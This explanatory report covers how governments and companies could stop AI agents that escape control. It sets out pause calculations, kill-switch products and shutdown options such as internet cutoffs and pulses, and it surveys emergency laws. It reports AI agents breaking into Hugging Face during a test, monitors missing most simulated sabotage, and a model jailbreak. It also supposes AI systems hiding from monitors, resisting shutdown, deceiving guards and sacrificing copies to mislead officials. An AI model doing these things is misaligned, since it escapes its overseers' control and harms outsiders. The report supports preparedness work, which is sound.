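A simple rule is to pause when the probability of serious harm, multiplied by the cost of that harm, exceeds the cost of pausing. Suppose a freight company's agents book lorries and a monitor raises an alarm. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Staff think there is a 2% chance that the agents are doing serious damage, which would cost $5 million. Checking will take three hours, and each hour without the agents costs $20,000. The comparison is

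0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000, against 3 × $20,000 = $60,000

so the company should pause, although there is a 98% chance that nothing is wrong. It should do so whenever the probability of harm is above 1.2%.

The answer changes if the company ignores damage to others. If $4 million of the harm would fall on outsiders, the company's own expected loss is only $20,000, and it would keep the agents running. The answer also changes if some agents are running elsewhere, so that a pause would prevent only part of the harm. If the pause would prevent half, the expected saving is $50,000, which is less than the cost of pausing.

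So far the harm has been a fixed sum. Now suppose that, if the alarm is real, the agents have already done $100,000 of damage, and that their activity and the total damage double every 30 minutes. Pausing cannot undo the first $100,000. If the check takes *t* hours, the expected saving from pausing before the check is

0.02 × $100,000 × (2^(2*t*) − 1)

and the pause costs $20,000 × *t*.

| Time needed to check | Further damage if the alarm is real | Expected saving from pausing first | Cost of pausing |
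|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $100,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 hour | $300,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 hours | $1.5 million | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 hours | $6.3 million | $126,000 | $60,000 |
| 5 hours | $102.3 million | $2.05 million | $100,000 |

Pausing before checking becomes worthwhile if the check will take longer than about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the probability of harm were 0.2% instead of 2%, the threshold would be about 4 hours and 23 minutes. A tenfold error in the probability therefore changes the threshold by only about two hours. When activity is growing this fast, staff should focus more on how quickly they can complete the check than on refining the probability.

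OpenAI's 30-minute limit on investigating a severe alert would allow one doubling in this example. If activity doubled every five minutes, the limit would allow six doublings, and the damage would be 64 times as large. On July 19 OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping its runs, long enough for activity to double 11 times at the freight company's rate and grow more than 2,000-fold. There is no evidence that the July agents' activity grew like this, and any such growth would eventually end as agents ran out of chips, money or targets.

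### Precautionary isolation after the October 2026 PHP flaws

In October 2026, website owners around the world had to make a similar decision. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, could let attackers take control of a server. Researchers had found several bugs in 2024, but these went unrepaired because they did not seem exploitable (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). Another team then used AI to help build attacks that worked. The danger came from hackers, many of them also using AI, rather than from agents acting on their own.

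PHP's maintainers warned users on the evening of October 20 and released a fix the next day. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that several governments took websites offline before the fix arrived, and that companies such as Nintendo did the same while they dealt with the flaws. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* also lists the Internet Archive among the major websites affected.

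Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, took a narrower measure. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company added rules at 3:02 UTC on October 21 to block the attacks. Such filtering can protect a site while leaving it open to visitors.

Attempts to exploit the flaws grew quickly. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands by 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands by two hours after it. A tenfold rise between the 45-minute and two-hour counts would mean doubling about every 23 minutes. The count had reached millions by early on October 22, so growth must have slowed considerably.

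Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen an attack succeed by then, but some attacks later succeeded. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government. However, the feared wave of website break-ins had mostly not happened by October 30.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of break-ins can't settle this, because the precautions may have prevented attacks or, as a German official told reporters, the flaws may have been harder to exploit than expected. It is fairer to judge server owners by what they knew on October 20, which was that they risked losing control of their servers and that a fix was due within a day. A broadcaster could reasonably restrict its website for a few hours. The choice was less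 obvious for the Japanese banks and airlines that took services offline, because their customers might have needed to move money or change a flight.

Most owners also had a clear point at which to reconnect, when they received the expected repair. But Greig quotes an estimate that about half of PHP websites run versions too old to receive it, so their owners would have to move to a newer version or find other protection. Responders to an agent incident could similarly have no obvious moment when reconnecting becomes safe. They might also be isolating systems that agents had already entered, which protects everyone else but still lets the agents damage what is inside.

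### What companies have built

A kill switch is any technical way to shut down an AI system on command. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that this means disabling or slowing several technical processes, and that a government order would still depend on the company's cooperation.

Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce claims the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

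This protection covers only agents that a company has set up properly. MuleSoft instructs customers to register each agent, give it an identity and connect it to the software through which it reaches its model. An agent that an employee installed without telling anyone would not be registered. Okta also describes its product as a kill switch, which an administrator has to operate by hand, disabling three separate components.

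OpenAI is building automatic shutdown for severe cases, while Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitors detect sabotage. Axios reports a test of the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, in which 40 simulated attacks were each run ten times. The monitors caught eight attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never, so on average they caught between about 23% and 47% of attacks in a single trial. An automatic shutdown system that relied on those monitors would have missed most attacks on the first attempt. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed.

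In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more ambitious mechanism in which AI chips would run only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence would stop whatever was running on them, in principle including copies of an agent that the developer cannot find. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need to be made harder to get around, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build it into all such chips. Chips already sold without it would keep working.

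### Copies elsewhere and services that cannot stop

All five measures require somebody to control the hardware or accounts the agents are using. Gruetzemacher warns responders to check this before relying on even his Class 1 measures, because a capable system may have spread to household devices or other equipment the authorities cannot easily reach. If a model has been stolen, the copy can keep running on someone else's servers after the developer stops the model on its own.

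Stopping a downloaded copy of an open-weight model depends on whoever hosts it. A cloud provider can suspend the account running the copy if it knows which account that is. When a copy runs on privately owned machines, responders need the owner's help or a legal way to seize or disconnect the machines.

When many organisations depend on one model, the developer may be able to stop all their agents at once, including those that essential services rely on. Suppose 300 hospitals use agents built on the same commercial model to book operations and order laboratory tests. If another customer's agents begin breaking into companies, the developer can suspend that customer without affecting the hospitals. But if the same behaviour appears in several unrelated accounts, the model itself may be at fault, and the hospitals' agents may have the same fault. Suspending the model would then disrupt all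 300 hospitals. Electricity and water companies could face the same risk.

The developer could instead let these customers' models answer questions but stop them from taking actions. Doctors could still ask for a summary of a patient's record, and staff would place orders themselves. The developer needs to know in advance which accounts belong to essential services, and hospitals need enough trained staff to take over the agents' tasks. A hospital could also keep a vetted open-weight model on its own machines as a backup, which would keep working during the suspension if it did not have the same fault.

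## Shutting down networks and power as a last resort

Targeting particular machines or accounts is not enough when agents spread faster than responders can find them, or when the agents control the administrator accounts responders would use to isolate them. Gruetzemacher thinks responders facing a widely spread system might well have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, because they could not tell which machines it depended on.

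Responders could shut down networks or power across a whole region without having to find each agent. To work, the shutdown would have to slow the agents' spread, disrupt their coordination and last until responders had removed them. It would also have to hinder the agents more than the responders, who need phones, computers and electricity too.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways of stopping a rogue AI, meaning one responsible for a loss of control. He defines loss of control more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, to include any case in which an AI operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. But the paper covers only the most extreme cases, in which the system has spread worldwide, or probably will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

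Vermeer chose options that might work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that would need lengthy negotiation, so his pessimistic findings don't apply to them.

### Electromagnetic pulses from space

A nuclear explosion in space can produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that causes voltage surges in wires and can damage connected electronics. In 1962 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb high above the Pacific, and the pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* recounts. In principle, a series of such explosions could destroy the computers and power grids that a rogue AI needs.

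Vermeer thinks this could work only if four assumptions held. One is that the pulses would damage the right equipment, which nobody can know for certain without setting off a real one. Buildings weaken the pulses, and a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside. Large data centres may be especially well shielded, so the pulses could wreck the power grid while many of the agents' computers survived.

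The United States would also need enough weapons. Each explosion delivers a strong pulse to only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 to cover the contiguous United States at more than 75% of peak strength. A tenth of the world's land is about 15 million square kilometres, which gives

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the affected areas would fit together without overlapping. The explosions would also have to be spaced out over time, since the atmosphere needs an unknown period to recover after each one.

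The third assumption is that the attack would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to resist. If the AI could restart from backups or keep using shielded robots, people would have crippled their own power and communications for little gain. The last assumption is that other nuclear powers would not retaliate.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack, and he concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option. They would be more practical against a few known data centres, but the authorities could cut the power to those buildings instead.

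### A global Internet shutdown

An Internet shutdown would be meant to stop agents from copying themselves to new machines and coordinating with one another. Vermeer considers two ways to disrupt the systems that direct traffic and one way to physically disconnect the equipment.

The largest network companies could stop directing traffic. This would work only if the US government controlled nearly all of them at once and they acted quickly, but most are probably based abroad. The agents would also have to be unable to set up fast routes of their own through smaller networks, which Vermeer doubts would be true of a highly capable system.

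Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses might be easier. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level are based in the United States, and the other three are in allied countries. But other networks keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. Software can also use numerical addresses directly, so a capable agent might carry on much as before while people lost access to nearly every website.

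Physical disconnection would be harder for agents to get around, but the Internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where separate networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disconnecting the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement. Even then, Vermeer expects traffic to slow rather than stop, because large companies have private links and some connections run through satellites. He considers a complete physical shutdown infeasible unless engineers first rebuild the Internet so that it can be disconnected quickly, but attackers or repressive governments could then use the same mechanism.

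Industrial equipment, banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all use the Internet, so a shutdown without preparation would do enormous economic damage and could endanger lives. Vermeer concludes that disrupting the systems that direct Internet traffic might be feasible for a time but is unlikely to be fully effective. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove it, and organise that work without the Internet.

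### Specialised AI against a rogue AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI that exist only as ideas. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on each machine and remove it.

Either kind would need strong hacking skills. Vermeer assumes developers could provide these, since the rogue AI would already have them. Digital vermin would also have to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. Ideally they would have a kill switch so people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it first.

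A hunter/killer AI would have to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter under control could also make it too weak to win. The hunter might make up for this with greater computing power, because it could use entire data centres while the rogue AI would have to rely on machines it had broken into.

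Both tools would do less damage to infrastructure than pulses or an Internet shutdown, though digital vermin would take computing power from other users of the machines they occupied. The main danger is that people would lose control of a second system. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than his other options but calls them highly speculative.

The July 2026 break-in grew out of a hacking test, which gives some reason for caution about hunter/killer AIs. Such an AI would need similar skills and permission to use them on other people's machines.

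Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly to remove a rogue AI that responders have already contained, because they do not immediately cut off the computers, networks and power it relies on. Vermeer suggests that responders could instead start with specialised AI, then shut down the Internet, and use pulses only if everything else has failed. If the specialised AI has to travel over the Internet, a shutdown would limit its reach too. Using it first avoids this problem but gives the rogue AI more time to spread.

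### What national Internet shutdowns show

Iran cut off Internet access nationwide twice in 2026, from January 8 to 25 and from March 1 to May 26. In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) found that some connections that seemed to have survived ran through foreign networks and never reached the point where Iran was blocking traffic. Iranian networks also kept announcing 80% to 88% of their address blocks, although traffic to those addresses was not delivered, so monitoring services that relied on the announcements could not detect the shutdown. To know whether a shutdown had worked, officials would have to test connections directly.

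Iran's government controls the country's main international links and has had years of practice, yet its shutdown still had gaps. Most democracies have neither that control nor that experience, so their shutdowns would probably have more gaps.

Estimates of what such shutdowns cost are unreliable. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* counts 212 major government shutdowns in 28 countries, which lasted 120,095 hours in total and cost $19.7 billion, including $11.9 billion in Russia. The average is about $164,000 an hour, but many of those hours refer to a single blocked app or one region.

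Top10VPN estimated these losses by entering the length and extent of each shutdown into a calculator that uses general economic statistics. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023) points out that this kind of calculation does not measure actual local effects, and it found no academic estimates that did. It proposes comparing places just inside and just outside the shutdown area, and applies this method to India, where several districts switched off mobile Internet from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. because of an exam. The method is better suited to measuring local losses, but it only works when somewhere nearby is still connected.

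The Internet Society estimates that shutting down the Internet in Italy for one day would cost close to $5 million, which is less than a tenth of 1% of the more than $6 billion Italy's economy produces each day. At the same rate, a worldwide shutdown would cost roughly $250 million a day, which is far too low to be believable. By comparison, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 while the Internet kept working, and the insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies alone.

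During a national shutdown, unaffected countries can still help. An Iranian company could move work to an office abroad, and foreign banks and suppliers were still operating. Iran has also spent years building a domestic network that can run some local services without the global Internet. A sudden worldwide shutdown would leave no unaffected country to help and would hit many places that have no such network. The existing estimates are therefore a poor guide to its total cost, though they suggest that the cost depends heavily on the shutdown's length, its area and the services affected.

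### What blackouts show

A network shutdown could lead a government to consider cutting electricity as well. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if the satellite service Starlink spread widely, the government would have to cut the country's electricity to shut off the Internet in a crisis. Agents with access to satellite equipment could pose the same problem by staying online through a network shutdown.

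Cutting the public electricity supply might not stop the agents quickly. Large data centres usually have batteries and generators, often with fuel for a day or more, so homes would lose power well before many of the computers did. If officials know which data centres are involved, they should shut those down directly. A regional power cut makes more sense when the agents are running on ordinary devices scattered across homes and offices, though even then some devices would keep running on laptop batteries or solar power.

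Accidental blackouts are the best guide to the damage.

| Blackout | Who lost power | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Ontario, August 2003 | About 50 million people | Up to four days in parts of the US | $4 billion to $10 billion in the US |
| Texas, February 2021 | More than 4.5 million homes and businesses | Up to several days, in freezing weather | $80 billion to $130 billion, including damage from the cold |
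| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Most of both countries' mainland | Less than a day for most people | About €1.6 billion in Spain |

The 2003 estimate comes from the joint US-Canadian investigation, the Texas one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, and the Spanish one from the employers' association CEOE. They count different things, but the Texas figure is more than 40 times the Spanish one, even though far fewer people were without power in Texas. The outage there lasted longer, and it left people without heating in cold that burst pipes. Multiplying the cost of a one-day blackout by the number of days would therefore give a misleading estimate for a longer one.

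Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the storm, many of them from the cold. In New York City, officials linked only a handful of deaths to the 2003 blackout, but a later study by Anderson and Bell estimated about 90. A government that relied on early official counts could badly underestimate how many people a deliberate power cut would kill.

Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco. If a whole continent shut down together, its grids could not draw power from their neighbours, and restarting them would probably take longer. Gruetzemacher expects the most severe shutdowns to affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. This is a judgement, because nobody has observed a blackout on that scale.

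Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for shutdowns on this scale because a false alarm would cause all this harm for nothing. However, he thinks a trigger with an extremely high threshold might be useful if a loss of control has already damaged people's ability to contain the system.

### When a partial shutdown could be enough

Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, accepts that a complete global network shutdown would be particularly difficult. He replies that responders can disrupt a rogue AI without one, although he thinks the AI would probably keep spreading.

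A simple calculation shows how a partial shutdown could still help. Suppose that 10,000 copies of an agent are running, that they would double every day if left alone, and that responders remove 40% of them each day. (These numbers are invented.) Each day the number of copies changes by a factor of

2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2

and after ten days there are about 62,000. Now suppose that a partial shutdown reduces growth before removal from 100% to 25% a day. The factor becomes

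1.25 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.75

and after ten days only about 560 copies remain. Responders gain ground whenever growth before removal is below about 67% a day, so they do not need to stop the spread completely.

However, the shutdown may also slow the responders down. Vodafone, which runs phone networks and opposes blanket shutdowns, warns that they hinder emergency communications and weaken cybersecurity monitoring. If responders could remove only 15% of the copies each day during the shutdown, the factor would be

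1.25 × (1 − 0.15) ≈ 1.06

and the number of copies would rise to about 18,000 in ten days. That is still fewer than without the shutdown, but the responders are no longer winning. Their own means of communication could matter as much as the number of connections they cut. And even in the better case, the 560 remaining copies could start spreading again if officials reconnected the networks too early.

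Slow connections hinder agents from copying themselves much more than from coordinating. Sending a one-terabyte model file takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. A page of instructions takes a fraction of a second at either speed. In 2025 Russia let through only about the first 16 kilobytes of data from many Western websites, which made most modern web services unusable. Top10VPN roughly estimates the cost at $3.73 billion. Sixteen kilobytes is enough for agents to message each other, so a restriction like this could badly harm ordinary users without stopping the agents from coordinating. It would also do little to stop agents from spreading to machines that already have a model they could use.

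Narrower measures can be much cheaper. During exams in 2025, Jordan disrupted messaging apps for no more than 90 minutes at a time, and only on a small number of mobile phone masts near exam centres. Top10VPN considered the effect too small to include in its totals. But Jordan knew where the exams were, while responders turn to a wider shutdown largely because they don't know where the agents are. They might still know which region has most of the agents, or which connections carry most of their traffic. Vermeer himself thinks disabling a small share of the Internet's physical connections could disrupt most traffic.

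### Whether a far more capable system would make response futile

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that once people face a rogue superintelligence, they have essentially already lost. Such a system could predict how governments might respond and avoid attention until none of those responses would stop it. Vox adds that if people know how bad their options are, the AI will probably know too. Vermeer's options also assume that people still control their governments and armed forces.

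One reply is that the first serious incidents may involve much weaker systems, like the agents behind the July 2026 break-in. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* argues that a somewhat more capable system might also be vulnerable. To become more powerful, it might have to design a successor, but it would first need a way to make that successor share its goals. If that problem is still unsolved, the system may consider a successor too risky and try to escape while its abilities are only about human level. Gruetzemacher similarly suggests that a system may take large risks if it expects its developer to replace it soon.

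This reply depends on how long AI systems remain at human level. If they stay there for several years, responders may face many incidents they can contain and learn from. If they pass it in a few weeks, plans for human-level agents could be out of date before anyone uses them.

The futility argument also gives some support to planning, because it implies that any agents responders manage to detect are more likely to be weak enough to stop. But detection doesn't prove weakness, since a capable system might sacrifice some of its copies to make officials think they had dealt with the problem.

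The other reply, from Gruetzemacher, is that even a superintelligence must obey physical and mathematical limits, so people don't need to outsmart it if their defences rely on those limits. For example, a computer cannot run without power, however intelligent its software is. He suggests that large power systems should have a physical shutdown control that nobody can override through a network. Robots could also be built to stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment under human control.

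Those limits constrain the machines, but an AI could still persuade or deceive the person guarding the shutdown control. Gruetzemacher recognises this and wants to close off the attacks most certain to succeed, so that the AI has to rely on ones that might fail or give it away. People would also have to install these controls before an incident. Physical limits restrict responders too, as Vermeer's figures for explosions, cables and exchange points show.

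*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses work by RAND researchers who are more hopeful than Vermeer's paper might suggest. They are optimistic about designing practical safeguards to protect US infrastructure from a superintelligence. If such safeguards worked, they would also help against a hostile state or a company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. These findings and Vermeer's could both be correct, because the safeguards would have to be in place beforehand, whereas Vermeer examined what the United States could do alone once a rogue AI had spread.

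Gruetzemacher hopes that strong defences and a credible threat of shutdown would deter an AI from trying to take over. Deterrence might work on a system that weighs its chances of success against the risk of failure. But the threat could encourage a system to hide for longer, or to act before the defences were ready.

The objection that a shutdown would be futile is stronger against carrying one out than against planning for one. Suppose that shutting down a region's power could stop the agents in only one in five of the incidents serious enough to consider it. Preparing could still be worthwhile, because exercises and physical controls cost little compared with a catastrophe. But in the other four incidents, ordering the shutdown could kill people without removing the threat. Before ordering one, officials would need some evidence that the agents depended on the power or networks to be cut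 off.

Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but was even more sceptical about using AI against a rogue AI. Vermeer thinks a catastrophe causing human extinction is unlikely, but that less extreme losses of control are likely enough to prepare for. He found no reliable way to stop an AI that had already spread worldwide, so he puts the most weight on preventing that spread. He also urges governments to plan together in advance, which could make rapid local and national measures possible and reduce the pressure to attempt a global one.

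## National laws and powers to order a shutdown

A company can stop agents on its own machines, but only a government can force an unwilling company to stop its agents, or make several companies do so at once. To do this within hours, an official must already have the legal authority. The main powers in four jurisdictions differ widely in what officials must show and how long their orders last.

| Power | Who decides | What they may order | What they must establish | How long it lasts | Appeal |
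|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US: AI Kill Switch Act (a bill)** | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Restricting, suspending or shutting down an AI system | That a "covered incident" has occurred | No limit | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| **US: export controls** | Commerce Department | A licence requirement for giving foreigners access | A national security ground, which can stay confidential | Until the department lifts it | Mostly within the department; limited court review |
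| **China: emergency and cybersecurity law** | Local government or the State Council, depending on severity | Emergency measures, including limits on network traffic in an area | That an emergency has happened or is about to | Until officials judge the danger under control | Little independent review of top-level decisions |
| **EU: AI Act** | European Commission | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose model | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | To the EU's courts within two months |
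| **UK: Civil Contingencies Act** | Government ministers | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could | A threat of serious damage that existing law cannot deal with in time | 30 days, or 7 if Parliament does not approve | To the courts; Parliament can also cancel or change the measures |

Lawmakers designed only the first of these for AI systems that escape control, and it has not passed.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

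Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the sponsors already had a proposal when the break-in drew attention to the subject. Kingdon thought most laws get a chance to pass in this way.

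The bill would cover a company that runs an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt a new model until the year after its release, because it would have no earlier revenue. A court might instead count revenue from all of a developer's large models together. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would do this.

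Covered companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary could order a company to act after any of four kinds of incident:

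- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

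That last definition is wider than RAND's and far wider than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It does not require damage or difficulty in regaining control. The bill lists serious examples, such as an agent obtaining its own model file without permission, but does not limit the term to them. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against an extreme response to a trivial incident would be the requirement that the Secretary's action be "proportionate" to the incident.

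The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning that agents were about to escape would not be enough. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) describes shutdowns in the event of an "imminent or catastrophic-risk event", but the bill's text does not allow emergency orders for imminent events.

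The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not released the model involved, whereas the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model. But nobody should have to settle this argument during an attack. The exemption makes sense for an agent that resists shutdown inside a sealed test, and the sponsors could limit it to tests that affect nobody outside.

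After receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn affected users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this, with a visit if necessary. It would also have to report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The model would stay off in the meantime, and if the Secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before this first stage of appeal ended. The bill does not make orders expire, so an order would continue until the department lifted it or a court overturned it.

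Defying an emergency order could cost a developer $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million. The larger penalty would ruin a developer that barely met the revenue condition, since its revenue would be about $1.4 million a day. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $20 million in about three and a half hours. The largest companies are probably more threatened by another clause, which lets the department ask the Attorney General to take them to court.

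In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. After that, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government had already forced a company to withdraw AI models, even though it had no such law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

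The government was worried about people misusing Fable 5, not about agents acting on their own. Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says instead that the company had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

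These accounts contradict each other on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the order did not show which was right because it gave no details of the government's concern.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department had used this method to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country.

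A larger problem is whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The user receives text while the model stays on Anthropic's servers, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign developers copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. But the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

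On June 26 the government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press reports that this also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on July 1 that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

The episode shows that a government can get a cooperative developer to withdraw a commercial model worldwide very quickly, but not that export law would work against agents that had escaped control. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using both models, and so could agents working for American companies on American servers. The order also shut out some of the people best placed to repair a fault. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*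 (2026) notes that it cut off cyber defenders in partner countries too.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for reviewing new models before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called the June directive the same regime that the order had ruled out, with less process. The left-leaning Center for American Progress also concluded that the review was now voluntary "in name only".

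Officials finished the review process by August 1 but did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president in September to publish it. If companies don't know which findings would lead to an order, they cannot prepare for one, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying the same test to every developer.

### The White House Accord and the CNAS proposals

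On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI of all kinds. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. The Accord set no dates, but on December 3 the White House announced some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company is to do:

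- By December 31, 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The controls are directly relevant to the July break-in. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". Better monitoring could give responders more time, and an auditor might notice that the staff who restart a test don't know what their colleagues have seen. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

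None of these commitments would help much once an emergency had begun, because they do not establish who may declare one, whom a company should call, or what happens if a company refuses to stop. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud services, did not sign, although the government would need their help immediately in an incident involving accounts at several cloud companies.

Eight months before the break-in, the Center for a New American Security's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) proposed a fuller set of preparations. It recommends making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, the lead agency for AI risks and giving it enough money to do the job. Officials would write contingency plans for particular scenarios so they could change policy quickly, and a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case companies stopped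 cooperating.

CNAS wants AI companies to help update the government's incident-response playbooks and join a centre for exchanging warnings. Agencies, companies and nonprofits would rehearse together and review each incident afterwards. American officials would also discuss emergency practice with other countries, including adversaries.

Much of this needs staff and money more than new law. A working warning centre could have helped in July, when Hugging Face had an address belonging to OpenAI but did not know whose agents were attacking it. But the incident response proposals do not include a power to shut anything down. CNAS worries that blunt regulation would slow American companies, and argues that a disaster is more likely to produce such regulation if the government is unprepared. The June order partly supports this argument, because officials had no suitable procedure and used one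 designed for exports.

### Older American powers over networks and electricity

Wider shutdowns would depend on laws that Congress wrote for other emergencies. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how far this power applies to the Internet, and an accident involving an American company's agents would be very unlikely to qualify as a threat of war.

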